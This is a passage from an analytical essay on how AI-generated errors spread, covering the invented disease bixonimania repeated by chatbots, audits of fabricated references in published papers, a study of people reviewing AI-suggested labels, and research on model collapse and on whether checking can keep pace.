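Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which credits *Nature*. Some questions named the disease, while others described only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Thunström gave only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

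Thunström emphasises training data, especially Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But the first answers came within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to train and release a model, so those answers more likely came from retrieval. Later answers could have come from either training data or retrieval.

The second study, *Bixonimania* (2024), lists its authors under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. It describes its participants as "made-up individuals", thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob from *The Simpsons*, and reports skin types Q to Z on a scale that has only six types. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in the title. Two of those are dated 2023, before the disease had a name, so a reader who trusted the list would think other researchers had already studied the disease.

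*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a journal study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the fake study. The invented disease thus reached a journal as well as chatbots. The case doesn't show that a chatbot led the researchers to the fake study, because they may have found it through an ordinary search or someone else's reference list. Thunström says the article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she gives no comparison of their answers before and after it appeared.

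A program that checks whether references exist would have accepted this one, because the fake study was a real document on a real server.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models also invent references, and researchers can count them by searching for the titles. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues did so for biomedical papers in *Fabricated citations*, a letter that *The Lancet* published on 7 May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They compared each reference with the record for the identifier it gave, then searched four databases for those that didn't match. They counted a reference as fabricated if none contained its title.

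Of the 97.1 million references that could be verified, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. These came from 2,810 papers, most of which had only one or two. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. It reached one in 277 over the first seven weeks of 2026, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports. That is a tenfold increase since 2023. The widely quoted twelvefold increase is apparently in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which grew faster because some papers contain several.

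The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references were probably genuine. Causes other than AI are also possible. Topaz and colleagues found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, and note that changes in which journals the archive includes may have contributed. But the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have started to appear.

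Smaller audits also found increases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that, after manual checks, one computing education conference had 3 hallucinated references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent meeting.

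Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method to check 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Typing errors and database gaps had always made some references impossible to match, so the researchers took the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

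The PubMed Central figure is about 20 times the *Lancet* audit's implied rate for late 2025, roughly 0.013% of the references it could verify. One reason may be that the *Lancet* audit started from references with an identifier, which many invented references may lack. The PubMed Central figure could also include genuine references that became harder to match, for example because of delays in indexing recent work. Both audits show a steep rise, but the true number of fabricated references is much less certain.

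Later checks remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, other articles have cited some of the fabricated references, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

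Copying can eventually hide a fabricated reference from audits. Google Scholar lists works that it has found only in other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for publications that don't exist. Their own method would accept an invented title that enough authors had copied, because it counts a reference as genuine if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title.

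The real scientists named in the invented references have 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in papers with hallucinated ones also lean towards prominent authors. Checking whether references exist would not detect this bias in the genuine ones, although it probably affects far more references. The bias doesn't prove that AI chose them, since inexperienced authors may also cite famous names more often.

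### When accepted errors become labels

Many developers have an AI system suggest labels for training data and ask people to correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a firm's direct greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. They judged whether each value was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and experts had established the right answers.

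The experiment randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether people had to supply the correct value when they rejected a suggestion, and whether they could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The scores covered only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong.

Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The lack of feedback may explain why early errors had no effect, as in the experiments on consistently wrong assistants. Requiring people to supply a correction made them reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. They accepted more errors as a result, but their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model.

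Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

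But the test favoured sceptics, because rejecting all seven suggestions would score 57% and accepting them all would score only 43%. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, the same scepticism might lower accuracy. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Since everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made without them.

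How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 tables and makes 50 mistakes with digits and 50 with the rules. At these rates, about 9 digit mistakes and 35 rule mistakes would remain after review. Rule mistakes would grow from half of the errors to four fifths, so a model trained on the corrected labels could learn the misreading of the rules as though people had confirmed it. Each catch rate comes from very few tables, but the example shows how review can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more systematic.

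Beck and colleagues warn that such errors can pass into the next generation of models, but they didn't train a model on the labels. A developer who tests a model on the same labels may miss the problem, because an answer that repeats the accepted mistake will count as correct.

### Training on AI-generated text

Published AI text can enter a later model's pretraining data, and developers also generate text for training. Training on AI text can remove less common accounts even if the text has no factual errors. In the earlier example of accounts A and B, B appears in 10% of the human-written documents but in about 1.2% of a model's output at a temperature of 0.5. If the next model learns only from that output and writes at the same temperature, B's share falls to about 0.015%.

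Rare accounts can also disappear by chance. If a model gives an account 1% of the time and writes 100 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A later model trained only on those documents could not then recover the account.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) made this problem widely known. The researchers trained each new version of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. The models lost rare content first, and later versions produced increasingly repetitive and nonsensical text. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

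Replacing old data matters a great deal in these experiments. In another 2024 paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data with new text in each round and adding the new text to the old data. Models got steadily worse when the old data was replaced, but not when the original data and all the later text stayed in the training set. Keeping the old data is closer to how the web grows, since older pages mostly remain available.

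Mixing human-written text with model output can prevent collapse without removing the bias. In the example of accounts A and B, suppose half of the training documents in each round are the original human-written ones and half come from the latest model. B's share then settles at about 5%, half its share of the human-written text. This calculation also assumes that developers can tell which documents people wrote, which is much harder for text published after chatbots became common.

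Filtering is another remedy, and its value depends on whether the filter makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose 10 of 100 generated claims are false. If a checker removes 8 of them along with 9 true ones, 2.4% of the remaining 83 are false. If the checker shares most of the model's errors and removes only 2 false claims along with the same 9 true ones, 9% of the remaining 89 are false, compared with 10% before filtering. Proof checkers avoid this problem for mathematical claims, but a filter for general web text must rely on rougher signs of quality. It may also discard rare accounts, like those on the filtered-out pages behind ElephantBench.

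### Whether checking can keep up

Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, argues that these problems belong to a larger one, in which AI helps people produce claims faster than institutions can check them. He describes three processes that reinforce one another. Claims multiply faster than the capacity to verify them, AI text returns to the corpus and makes later text more uniform, and overloaded reviewers start judging by fluency and familiar form. He writes the first as

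R(t) = dC/dt − dV/dt

where V is the volume of claims and C is the capacity to check them. If R stays below zero, Singh expects the system to move towards collapse, a state in which people can no longer trace claims back to evidence. He measures reviewers' fatigue as F = L/(A · Q), where L is the load of recycled AI material, A is the available attention and Q is the ability to tell good claims from bad. Doubling the load therefore doubles F unless attention or skill increases too.

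The first formula can be misleading because it compares rates of growth. The gap between volume and capacity is a better warning sign. Suppose a journal can check 1,000 papers a month and receives 500. If monthly submissions grow by 20 papers each month and capacity by 10, R is −10, but the journal won't have a backlog for more than four years. Another journal that can check 500 papers a month and receives 1,000 has a serious problem even if R is positive.

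Singh analyses no new data but proposes measurements and tests that could prove him wrong. The evidence for the first process is fairly good. Fabricated references are increasing, and most pass the checks that Zhao and colleagues examined. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but by 2025 they were publishing at a similar rate. This fits the idea that AI helps less experienced authors produce more papers. The evidence doesn't show that reviewers have become worse, since journals often missed faulty references before AI.

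The evidence for collapse is much weaker. Singh relies partly on experiments like those of Shumailov and colleagues, which were run under harsher conditions than ordinary training. He predicts that text will become less diverse, but *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that models' claims were becoming more diverse. The best model on AA-Omniscience also answers most of the benchmark's specialised questions correctly from memory, which would be surprising if training data had already lost most rare knowledge. Neither result rules out a later decline or a loss confined to poorly documented subjects. State media in training data can also bias a model's answers without making it less capable.

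AI can also increase the capacity to check claims, which Singh expects to grow more slowly than the volume of claims. The *Lancet* team used AI to audit 97.1 million references, far more than people could have looked up by hand, and a publisher could run a similar check on every manuscript before review. This answers Singh's concern well for errors that a program can look up, but less well for citations of a genuine paper that doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider those both more common and harder to detect. To catch the bixonimania citation, a person or an AI system would have had to read the fake study and notice that its participants were made up.

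Errors can also stay in the record after someone finds them. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland. The article that cited bixonimania remained published for 16 months before its retraction, and the fake study stayed online for 23 months. A chatbot that retrieves current pages can stop repeating a false claim once those pages change, but a model that learned the claim in training may continue to repeat it until its developer retrains it.
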